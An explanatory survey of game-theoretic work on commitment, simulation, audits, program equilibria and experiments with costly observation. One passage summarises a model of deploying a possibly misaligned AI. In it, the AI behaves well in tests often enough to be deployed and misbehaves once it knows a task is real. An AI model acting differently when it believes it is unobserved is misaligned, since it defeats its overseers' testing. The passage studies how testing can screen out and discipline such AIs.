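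The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if he is caught. The inspector loses 1 if a violation goes undetected and 1/2 if he catches it, because even a failed attempt to divert nuclear material is bad for him. The inspector should use his inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. If the inspectee violates in the first period, he expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If he waits, there is a 1/3 chance that the inspector will use up the inspection, leaving the inspectee free to violate in the second period, so he again expects 1/3.

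Without commitment, the inspectee must violate in the first period two thirds of the time, or the inspector would prefer to save his inspection. The inspector loses 2/3 on average. If he commits to inspecting in the first period with the same 1/3 probability, the inspectee can wait, and the inspector loses only 1/3. As in the savings game, the inspector gains from commitment without inspecting more often in the first period. Unlike Alice, he can't prevent every violation, because he has too few inspections.

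An inspection can also raise a false alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allow for this in a model where the inspector tells the inspectee the procedures in advance. They find that the inspectee still obeys the rules under reasonable assumptions.

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a lender can pay to verify how much a borrower's project has earned, and the contract settles in advance when she will verify. If the contract makes the borrower report honestly, she has no reason to pay for verification once she has his report, so her temptation is like Alice's. However, the lender pays to learn something the borrower knows, whereas Alice pays to learn what Bob will do. Kovařík and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare simulation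 with models in which a player pays to learn private information.

Several models drop the assumption that she will keep her word. In *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, an entrepreneur's payment to his financier depends on a return that only he can see. If the financier can't commit to an auditing plan, the entrepreneur's best strategy is to sometimes lie about the return. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* reaches the same conclusion about insurance customers who can exaggerate a loss. The best contract in that model pays too much for large losses and, on average, too little for small ones. Bob defects 7% of the time for the same reason that the entrepreneur and the customers lie.

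In these models, auditing without commitment also has a drawback that is missing from the savings game, where the payoffs are fixed. If two people can write their own contract, they may distort it to give the auditor a reason to audit. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) considers a principal who buys goods from an agent without knowing whether his production costs are high or low. If she can't commit to an audit, the contract has to give him a reason to comply and her a reason to audit. She audits more often than she would with commitment, and she asks an agent with high costs to produce more than she would if she knew his costs. In the savings game, Alice audits at nearly the same rate with and without commitment only because she and Bob can't change the terms of their deal.

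### A promise to refuse

So far Alice has had to commit only to simulating Bob's robot. She always wants to act on what she learns, since she gains from trusting an honest robot and from walking away from a dishonest one. If the robot can randomise unpredictably, committing to simulate it is no longer enough, because Bob sets its cooperation rate so low that she gains nothing by trusting it.

Alice therefore also has to promise to refuse robots she would rather accept. Take the trust game in which both players earn 20 from cooperation, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100 if he steals, and each simulation costs Alice 2. Suppose Alice commits to simulating every robot and trusting only those that cooperate at least 90% of the time. Bob's best response is to send a robot that cooperates exactly 90% of the time. Alice then earns 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 6, and Bob earns 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 =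 28. Without her commitment, both get nothing.

To test her promise, Bob could send a robot that cooperates 89.9% of the time. Alice has already paid the fee, and trusting this robot would earn her almost 8, so she must be able to keep her promise to refuse even when breaking it would gain her that much. A stricter demand earns her more but requires a stronger promise. These figures also follow from the payoffs and are not in the paper.

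| Lowest cooperation rate Alice accepts | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Commitment power Alice needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 28 | 8 |
| 95% | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| 100% | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Alice's payoff equals her commitment power minus the fee, up to 18, so simulation is worth nothing to her unless she can withstand a temptation larger than the fee. Bob could instead bind himself to cooperate, but he would have to withstand a temptation of 80, while Alice's demand for 90% requires her to withstand only 8.

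Alice can reduce the cost a little by simulating less often. Bob might then send a robot that always defects, which would earn him 100 whenever she trusts it without simulating. But he prefers the 90% robot, which earns him 28 every time, as long as she simulates more than 72% of the time. At that rate she earns about 6.6 instead of 6.

An independent tester could make such a promise credible by setting a fixed pass mark, if the tester gains nothing from a sale. Bob also has to know the pass mark before he designs the robot. Otherwise he will design one that Alice would have accepted without the pass mark but will now refuse, and they will both lose the deal.

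### A promise not to look

In the password game, Alice needs to make the opposite promise. Bob stays out of their joint business when she could cheaply learn his password by simulating him and then take his share. She would gain 100 from the theft and pay *c* for the simulation, so her temptation is 100 − *c*. If she can make a commitment not to steal that withstands this temptation, Bob joins and both earn 100.

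Cheaper simulation makes this promise harder to keep. At a fee of 60, Alice needs commitment power of 40, but at a fee of 2 she needs 98. If she had some other reason to simulate Bob, she would already have paid the fee and would need the full 100. In the savings game, cheaper simulation instead makes Alice's promise easier to believe, because the commitment power she needs falls along with the fee.

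The four-way comparison also classes these tools as complements. Without commitment, access to simulation that uses few resources lowers each player's payoff from 100 to 0. With commitment, both still get 100. Commitment therefore raises the value of simulation from −100 to 0, although nobody benefits from simulating. Calling the tools complements means that each is worth more alongside the other. It doesn't mean that people should have both, since these players would do just as well without simulation.

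Alice may also want, for her own sake, to promise not to simulate Bob. In the commitment game, being able to simulate him at a cost of 0.2 can leave her worse off. Knowing his action is never worth more than 2/3 to her, so if she accepts a penalty of more than 0.47 for each simulation, the total cost exceeds the benefit and she never simulates him. Bob then goes back to the action that gives her a payoff of 2. His own payoff falls from 2 to 1, so he would rather she didn't make the promise.

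### The cheapest combination

Judging simulation on its own can understate its usefulness, because people usually have several ways to build trust and can combine them. Without commitment, simulation leaves some theft in the savings game and does nothing for Alice in the game with the randomising robot. A fairer measure of a tool is how much it lowers the total cost of reaching a good outcome when the players use the least costly combination available.

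Suppose Alice wants Bob's robot to deliver a package, and Bob could gain 900 by having it steal the package instead. Bob could commit to delivering it, but his commitment would have to withstand a temptation of 900. Alice could threaten to beat him up if he steals it, but carrying out the threat would risk prison, which would cost her the equivalent of 100,000. If a programmer can check the robot's code for 100, Alice can instead promise to have it checked before she hands over the package. She would save only 100 by breaking that promise, so simulation still depends on commitment here, but on a much weaker one.

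How much money this saves depends on the price of commitment. In the earlier pricing example, the strongest available contract cost $100 and could withstand a temptation of at most $100,000, so Bob could bind himself only if Alice entrusted him with $80,000 instead of all her savings. The table compares this smaller deal with the arrangements that use simulation, assuming that the simulation fee is $7,000 and each player pays their own lawyer.

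| Arrangement | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob binds himself, in the smaller deal | $20,000 | $19,900 | $39,900 |
| Alice simulates without a commitment | $16,250 | $25,000 | $41,250 |
| Alice binds herself to simulate 5/6 of the time | $19,067 | $25,000 | $44,067 |
| Bob signs the $100,000 contract and Alice binds herself to simulate half the time | $21,400 | $24,900 | $46,300 |

The best total comes from combining commitment and simulation. Bob's contract costs him $100 and saves Alice more than $2,300 in simulation fees, so she could easily repay him. Considering simulation and the contract only separately would miss this combination, because the contract alone is too weak to support the full deal.

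A regulator could also use simulation to make its rules cheaper to enforce. It would otherwise have to fine Bob more than $125,000 for theft. With simulation, it could instead fine Alice a little over $7,000 if she trusts him without checking, or pay the programmer. The smaller fine is easier to collect, although Alice may resent paying it.

Simulation can also support a long relationship as it nears its end. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will make exactly 12 deals. Bob would steal in the last one, so Alice wouldn't trust him then. He would therefore have no later deal to protect in the one before it and would steal there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first deal. Now suppose Alice commits to simulating Bob in the last few deals, and one theft or failed simulation ends the relationship. If *m* deals remain after the current one, honesty is worth 25(1 + *m*) to Bob,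 and cheating is worth 150(1 − *s*) if Alice simulates him with probability *s*. She therefore has to simulate him just over 5/6 of the time in the last deal, 4/6 in the one before, and so on down to 1/6 in the fifth from last. Before that, the prospect of later deals is enough to keep him honest.

On average, Alice pays for about 2.5 simulations over the whole relationship, costing $17,500. If she treated each of the 12 deals separately, she would need about ten, costing $70,000. The saving grows with the length of the relationship because she only ever has to simulate in the last five deals.

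These examples give good reason to judge simulation together with other tools, but they don't prove a general theorem. Simulation reduces the commitment needed in the savings and delivery games, because checking Bob costs much less than he could steal, but it increases the commitment needed in the password game. The measure also doesn't determine who should pay, since the cheapest combination for the pair may be worse for one of them unless the other compensates them.

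### When Alice has to follow through

Alice can sometimes benefit from simulation without committing to it. Suppose she deals with companies whose behaviour is already fixed, and one in ten is dishonest. If she trusts blindly, she earns 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 on average. If she simulates each company for 7, she earns 0.9 × 25 − 7 = 15.5. She will simulate every time without having promised to, because her checks don't change how many companies are dishonest. Whether she will follow through becomes a problem only when the prospect of a check changes what the other side does.

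Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these two effects screening and disciplining. Screening means identifying bad agents and rejecting them, while disciplining means giving them a reason to behave well. Both occur in the unbound equilibrium of the savings game, since Alice catches most of the dishonest assistants and the risk of being caught keeps Bob from sending more.

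In the model, a principal decides whether to deploy an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning it wants to act against her interests. She can't punish the AI, but she can test it as often as she likes before deciding. The AI knows how the tests work but can't tell a test from the real task, and it doesn't remember earlier tests. It therefore has to behave well with the same probability every time. A misaligned AI that always behaves well gains nothing from being deployed, while one that always misbehaves will fail the tests.

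Suppose half of all AIs are misaligned. The principal gains 1 if the AI she deploys behaves well and loses 1 if it misbehaves. A deployed misaligned AI gains 3 by misbehaving and loses 1 by behaving well. If she doesn't deploy the AI, both get 0. If she deploys without testing, her average payoff is 0. If she could identify and reject every misaligned AI, her average payoff would be 0.5.

She can reach 0.5 without committing. In equilibrium, she runs two tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in both. A misaligned AI's best response is to behave well half the time, so it passes both tests one time in four. When she deploys a misaligned AI, it is as likely to help her as to harm her, so she loses nothing on average. She has no reason to break this rule, because an AI that has passed both tests is probably aligned, and deploying one that has failed either test would gain her nothing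 on average.

If she can commit, she can do better by using the misaligned AIs too. She runs many tests, sets the passing mark at just under 75% good behaviour, and deploys any AI that meets it. A misaligned AI is willing to meet this standard because it still gains a little from being deployed. She then deploys nearly every AI, and her payoff approaches 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.75.

This rule works only if she would refuse an AI that behaved well in, for example, 70% of the tests, even though deploying this clearly misaligned AI would still earn her 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the AI expects her to give in and deploy it, it will behave worse, just as Bob lowers his robot's cooperation rate when he knows that Alice won't refuse it. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, the principal can never earn more than she would by identifying and rejecting every misaligned AI. She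 can still screen AIs, but she loses the additional benefit of disciplining them.

Screening depends on commitment if the AI can remember earlier tests. The principal can then keep it uncertain about whether it is being tested only by randomising the number of tests. If she can commit to doing this, she can again get close to 0.75 in the example. If she can't, she gets no more than she would without testing, by deploying either every AI or none, which is zero here.

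| Principal's highest payoff in the example | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can't remember earlier tests** | close to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **AI remembers earlier tests** | close to 0.75 | 0 |

The reason is that there must be a largest number of tests she would ever run. An AI that has passed that many knows that the next task is real, so a misaligned one misbehaves. Until then it behaves exactly like an aligned AI, so she learns nothing about which kind she has. To catch it earlier, she would sometimes have to deploy an AI after few tests or none, so that a misaligned one might misbehave in a test, taking the chance that it was real. With half of all AIs misaligned, she won't trust one blindly like this unless she has committed to doing so in advance.

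## Theory: players who can simulate each other

So far only Alice has been able to simulate the other player. If Bob could simulate her too, his program might run hers, which would run his again, and neither would ever finish. Researchers study this problem with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's code and then chooses that player's action.

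### Programs that read each other

In the savings game, only Bob is tempted to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Without programs, both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each.

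McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 all proposed the same simple solution. Alice and Bob each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, that player gets at most 1. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

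In this model, players can both commit and simulate. Submitting a program is a commitment, because the player can't change it afterwards. Reading the other player's program is a form of simulation, because the code determines what that program will do. The binding cost *k* and the simulation cost *c* are both zero, and the players know the code is genuine.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support a very wide range of outcomes, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the most they can secure when everyone else tries to hold them down, and in this game it is 1. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives a lopsided example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they would get 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. The exploited player accepts this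 because any other program would get her only 1.

When programs compare texts, tiny differences can prevent cooperation. If Bob's program has an extra space, or says "defect if the programs differ" instead of "cooperate if they match", both programs defect. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that such proofs may be impossible if the other program is a large neural network.

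### Copying a simulated opponent

A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

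Suppose both players submit this program. Alice's program may simulate Bob's, which may simulate Alice's, and so on, but each program ends the chain with probability *e*. The chance that the chain contains at least *n* simulations is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Summing these chances over all *n* ≥ 1 gives the expected number of simulations, (1 − *e*)/*e*. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always get 2.

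Now suppose that Alice submits a program that defects with probability *d*. Bob's program simulates hers with probability 1 − *e* and copies what it finds, so it defects with probability (1 − *e*)*d*. Alice gains 1 when she defects and loses 2 when Bob's program does. On average she gets

2 + *d* − 2(1 − *e*)*d* = 2 − (1 − 2*e*)*d*.

This is never more than 2 if *e* is at most 1/2, so she gains nothing by defecting, however rarely she does it. Her program also can't cooperate only in simulations, because it receives the same code as input whether it is simulated or run for real.

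| *e* | Expected simulations in each player's chain | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1.02 |

A smaller *e* punishes defection more but uses more computation. Oesterheld agrees with Filan that much of this computation is wasted, since the programs go back and forth until one stops. He suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the other program and work out the result without running the whole chain.

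This program's main advantage is that it responds only to behaviour. Bob can add spaces, rearrange the code or choose a different *e* of at most 1/2, and the two programs will still cooperate. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with some programs that rely on proofs. The simplest of these cooperates if it can prove that, whenever it cooperates, the other program will too. This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move.

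### Charging for simulation

The equilibrium breaks down if simulation has any cost at all. Suppose that each simulation costs *c* and that each player pays for the whole chain their program starts. If both players submit Oesterheld's program, each gets 2 − *c*(1 − *e*)/*e*. With *e* = 1/4 and *c* = 0.02, for example, each gets 1.94. But if Alice submits a program that always cooperates, Bob's program still cooperates with it, and she gets the full 2. If Bob expects her to do this, he does best to submit a program that always defects, which gets him 3. (This calculation follows from the payoffs and isn't in Oesterheld's paper.)

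The equilibrium can break down even if Alice still simulates some of the time. She and Bob can each save money by raising their own *e*, and once Alice's is above 1/2, Bob gains by always defecting. The savings game has the same problem, even though only one player simulates, because Alice would rather skip the fee if she expects Bob to be honest.

One remedy is to defect against programs that always cooperate. Oesterheld's program could first check whether the other program ever looks at its opponent. However, a program that looked only once in a hundred times would pass this check and save nearly as much computation as one that never looked. A better test is whether the other program would cooperate with one that always defects, but this test requires extra computation.

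Oesterheld also doubts that it is wise to exploit programs that always cooperate. Bob might choose his program at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates and each later one cooperates only if Alice's program would cooperate with the one before it. When Alice's program meets the one that always cooperates, it may therefore be inside a simulation, and defecting there could lead Bob's program to defect in the real game.

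Players can still cooperate some of the time despite the charge for simulating if they have few programs to choose from. Suppose the charge is 0.02 and they can submit only Oesterheld's program with *e* = 1/4, a program that always cooperates or one that always defects. In one equilibrium, each player chooses Oesterheld's program two thirds of the time, the defecting program 6% of the time and the cooperating program the rest of the time. Each gets 1.88 on average. If the charge rises a little, players choose the defecting program more often but Oesterheld's just as often, which is the same pattern as in the savings game. This equilibrium disappears if players can submit any program and there is no charge for reading code, because Alice could then submit a program that recognises all three and cooperates only with Oesterheld's.

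Alice and Bob could also commit to using Oesterheld's program before they submit anything. In the example with *c* = 0.02, each would save only 0.06 by breaking this commitment, but would gain 1 by breaking a direct promise to cooperate. As in the savings game, simulation makes a much weaker commitment sufficient.

Text comparison avoids the problem if only simulation reduces payoffs, since two identical programs never need to simulate each other. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, discounts payoffs for all computation, including the time spent comparing texts. He multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps their program takes and δ is slightly below 1. His programs compare texts and, if the texts differ, simulate the other player's program and choose the action that is worst for that player.

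In Fortnow's model, Alice would lose by submitting a program that saves time by cooperating immediately. Its text would be different, so Bob's program would defect and she would get 0 instead of almost 2. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². With that δ, cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma would remain an equilibrium even if the comparison took 690 billion steps.

Fortnow's programs can therefore punish a player for skipping the check. Oesterheld's program ignores differences in code, which makes it more robust, but it also can't detect or punish a player who skips the check to save computation time.

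Even Fortnow's programs can't deter a player who can get her best payoff whatever the other player does. In one of his examples, Alice chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right. Alice gets 1 unless she plays Down and Bob plays Left, in which case she gets 0. If she plays Up, Bob gets 5 from Left and 4 from Right. If she plays Down, he gets 1 either way. If computing time didn't reduce payoffs, there could be a program equilibrium in which Alice sometimes plays Down, giving her 1 and Bob 3. But if it does, she would rather play Up immediately, and Bob can't punish her because Up always gets her 1. Fortnow shows that no equilibrium then comes close to those payoffs.

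*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies the more general case of games in which computation reduces a player's payoff, and shows that such games may have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if randomising reduces a player's payoff more than picking a fixed action does, a player whose opponent randomises would rather just play rock. The opponent would then switch to paper, and so on. The paper also gives conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting requires no simulation, so it remains an equilibrium however much simulation reduces a player's payoff.

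### What simulation can achieve when it is free

Even when simulation is free, Oesterheld's program can't support every outcome that text comparison can. For one thing, it doesn't work well with more than two players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. If *e* is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations may multiply forever.

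Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number on the list is below *e*, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it removes one or more numbers from the start and simulates all the programs, including itself, on the remaining list. Every simulation stops at the first number below *e*. The result resembles a repeated game in which programs with shorter lists play the earlier rounds, and later programs can respond to everything that happened in those rounds.

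Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can support any payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. But when *e* is small, the expected computing time is infinite unless the programs are run efficiently. If three programs use a list that gives nine earlier rounds, each program's chain contains 262,143 simulations, of which only 27 are different. Storing and reusing the results makes the expected computing time finite.

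If each program has its own private list instead, some outcomes become impossible. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. If one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, each of the others independently finds a defection in their own simulations three quarters of the time, so they both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16. The defector gets 10.75 on average. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate in line can still get about 10.66.

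With a shared list, the two could respond together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without one, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating. No one yet knows exactly which outcomes such programs can support. The problem doesn't arise in games like the prisoner's dilemma above, where the effect of each player's action on everyone's payoffs is the same whatever the others do. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends this line of work to players who may need one another's private information before they can cooperate.

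Sometimes only one program needs to simulate the other. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which a player can keep $3 or send it to another player, who receives $6 and can either return $4 or keep everything. The receiver submits a program that always returns $4. The sender's program simulates it twice and sends the money only if both simulations return $4. A single simulation wouldn't be enough, because the receiver could submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2.

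Alice could use the same approach in the savings game, but her program would have to simulate Bob's five times, because he has more to gain from stealing. Submitting this program commits her to walking away after a single defection, which is the kind of promise she needed when Bob's robot could randomise unpredictably. But five simulations at 7 each would cost 35, more than the 25 she gains from an honest deal.

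### Watching a simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) replaces the players' separate simulations with one that they watch together. Alice and Bob each delegate their choice to an AI agent, and a device simulates the two agents playing each other. Watching one simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents that have just watched it know they are now in the real game, so they defect.

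The simulated agents must therefore watch a simulation too, and so must the agents inside that one. To keep this from going on forever, each new simulation has a small chance, such as 1%, of not being run. The innermost pair then acts first. The next pair sees what they did and acts, and so on out to the real agents, whose choices are the only ones that affect the payoffs.

Suppose that every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection. An agent about to act can't tell whether it is real, and the chance that it is real is 1% however many simulations it has watched. If a real agent defects, its owner gets 3. If a simulated agent defects, all the later pairs see the defection and defect too, so the owner gets 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. A defector gets the same average payoff against Oesterheld's program when *e*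 is 1/100.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the probability that the device runs another simulation corresponds to the discount factor, which was δ in Bob's yearly deals. So the same range of outcomes is possible, including bad ones. For example, one agent could demand permission to cheat the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

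In the savings game, Bob's reputation kept him honest if δ was at least 5/6, so the device would have to run each new simulation with at least that probability. At 5/6, it would run an average of five simulations, which at 7 each would cost 35 of the 50 that honest dealing earns. Alice can build trust much more cheaply by simulating Bob on her own.

Kovařík and colleagues leave the effect of such costs to future work, but it depends on whether a player can avoid paying them. If Alice and Bob pay for the device in advance and it runs automatically, neither can save money by skipping a simulation, so the unravelling that affects Oesterheld's program doesn't occur. But they must first commit to using the device and letting their agents decide. Kovařík and colleagues expect players to make this commitment voluntarily, and only when each expects to do better than in the ordinary game.

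A limit on the number of simulations causes a different problem. If everyone knows the device can run at most three, an agent that has watched three knows it is real and defects. Cooperation then unravels back to the innermost pair, as trust did in Alice and Bob's series of exactly 12 deals. Kovařík and colleagues note that a fixed number of rounds can still support cooperation in some other games.

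The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues think this is possible in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give money to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Alice and Bob each submit a program that takes the donations from earlier simulations as input and outputs a new donation. Cecile runs the simulations on her own computer and donates only the final amounts. If the programs had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, she would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

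## Experiments with people: costly observation and announced audits

The players discussed so far have worked out their best strategies without error. Real people often don't, and this matters for commitment, because a leader who sometimes makes mistakes keeps his advantage more easily than one who never does. In laboratory experiments, students play leader-follower games for small sums, and the experimenter controls exactly what the follower can see. Field experiments involve larger sums and real officials, but the researcher controls much less.

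### Followers who may misread the leader

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's argument at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998. They used a game with the same structure as his and paid students in German marks. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

As in Bagwell's game, the leader should choose S only if his choice changes the follower's reply. No outcome pays both players the same, so they are less likely to choose an outcome just because it looks fair.

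Forty students played each of three versions for five rounds, half of them as leaders, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In one version, the follower saw the leader's choice. In the other two, she saw a signal that was wrong 1% or 10% of the time. The leader wrote his choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower wrote her reply on the sealed envelope and then opened it, so she found out after each round whether the signal had been right. Another 22 students played the 10% version for ten rounds.

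| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders playing S in the first round | In the last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, the leader plays C and the follower ignores her signal. Beginners facing 10% noise came fairly close to this but moved away from it with experience. In the ten-round session, all eight leaders who had started with C switched to S in the second round. Some later switched back, but nine of the 11 leaders played S in each of the last three rounds. The other two said afterwards that C had seemed less risky.

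Leaders learned to play S because followers believed the signal. In the noisy versions, followers who saw the signal for S replied with C about 8% of the time, compared with 10% when they saw the choice itself. With 10% noise, the tables show that followers played S after 94% of the signals for S and 12% of the signals for C. Against such followers, a leader would earn an average of about 4.3 marks from S and 3.8 from C.

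Huck and Müller suggest that experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. The leaders' choices in the last round are consistent with this, but the followers' choices fit less well. In that equilibrium, a follower who sees the signal for C should still play S 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% of the time with 10% noise. Over all rounds, followers did so only 22% of the time (4 of 18) with 1% noise and 12% of the time (10 of 84) with 10% noise.

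The followers were right to believe the signal, however, because leaders played C more often than the signal was wrong. Even in the last round with 1% noise, one leader in 20 played C, so a signal for C was more likely to be true than false. When followers believe their signals, the leader's best response is to play S. This supports Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument that followers are rarely certain enough of the leader's choice to ignore information about it. The experiment is better evidence that commitment keeps its value than that people play any particular equilibrium.

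Leaders also gave up some of their advantage when followers could see their choices perfectly. Huck and Müller attribute this partly to boredom, since only three of the 23 C choices in that version followed a bad experience with S. A few followers also gave up money to punish leaders who had played S. Alice has less reason to resent Bob's commitment, because she gains from it.

The published version by Huck and Müller (2000) covers four variants of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. One possible explanation was that people give way to whoever moves first, even if they can't see the move. Müller (1999) tested this in *The quality of the signal matters* and found that the quality of the signal explains the results, not knowledge of who moved first.

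### Followers who sometimes see nothing

In the experiments reported in *Noisy leadership* (Güth, Müller and Spiegel, 2006), followers either saw the leader's action perfectly or saw nothing. They were never misled, because they knew whether they had seen the action.

A textbook market illustrates the theoretical prediction. Suppose two firms, a leader and a follower, can produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If the follower never sees the leader's output, each firm makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If the follower always sees it, the leader makes 60 units and earns 1,800. If the follower sees it with probability *p*, the leader makes 120/(3 − *p*) units in equilibrium. When *p* is one half, the leader makes 48 units and earns 1,728, so it keeps nearly two thirds of the extra 200 it would earn if the follower always saw its output.

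Güth, Müller and Spiegel found that leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their actions, but less than the theory predicts. An earlier version of the study, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), reports that leaders didn't fully exploit their advantage. Followers who saw the leader's output also tended to produce slightly more than their best response, which lowers the price for both firms.

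In theory, commitment in this kind of market loses its value gradually if chance decides whether the follower sees the leader's action. If she has to pay to see it, even a small cost removes the whole advantage. These predictions differ even if she sees nothing in both cases, so an experiment in which observation is free can't show what happens when she has to pay.

### Followers who pay to look

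In Várdy's mixed equilibrium with Bagwell's payoffs, the follower looks half the time whether looking costs 0.05 or 0.45. This prediction is odd because most people would probably expect the follower to look less often when looking costs more.

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that commitment regains its value in a quantal-response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they expect others to do the same. To see what this implies for looking, suppose that players are about 1.65 times as likely to choose the better of two actions as the worse when its payoff is 0.1 higher, and about 12 times as likely when it is 0.5 higher. Suppose also that a follower who has looked always plays her best response. With Bagwell's payoffs, these assumptions give the following predictions, which are calculations, not experimental results.

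| Cost of looking | Follower looks, exact players | Follower looks, players who make mistakes | Leader's payoff, exact players | Leader's payoff, players who make mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 65% | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 57% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 0.45 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 4.0 |

When looking is cheap, the follower looks more than half the time, because the leader plays C often enough that the information is worth more than it costs. As the cost rises, she looks less and the leader has less reason to play S, so she starts playing C without looking. At a cost of 0.45, the leader plays S only 2% of the time and loses almost all of his advantage. The exact figures depend on how error-prone the players are.

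An experiment in which followers pay to look, such as *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004), can therefore test the theory by varying the cost. If looking is cheap, the leader's earnings are a weak test, since he earns close to 5 whether or not the players make mistakes. The follower's rate of looking is a better one. If it falls as the cost rises, even though the mixed equilibrium still exists, players aren't following that equilibrium.

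The theory predicts that Alice's rate of simulation doesn't depend on the fee either. If people in her role simulate less as the fee rises, Bob has more reason to defect than the theory predicts, and trust may break down at a fee well below 20.

Laboratory experiments like these isolate the effect of what the follower can see, but they leave out much of what makes commitment hard in practice. The experiment's rules bind the leader, so nobody has to pay for a contract or wonder whether it will hold. The stakes are also low. Huck and Müller's students earned about 25 marks on average, whereas Bob is deciding whether to steal $150,000.

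### A government that promises to look

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested a commitment to inspect in a field experiment with 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than the average annual village budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal, for example, by billing for more rock than it used or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked for free.

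The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of these projects. After villages received their funding but before they started building, Olken arranged for 283 of them to be told that the agency would definitely audit them. The other 325 kept the usual 4% chance. He chose whole subdistricts at random, because officials who saw auditors in the next village might otherwise have expected a visit too.

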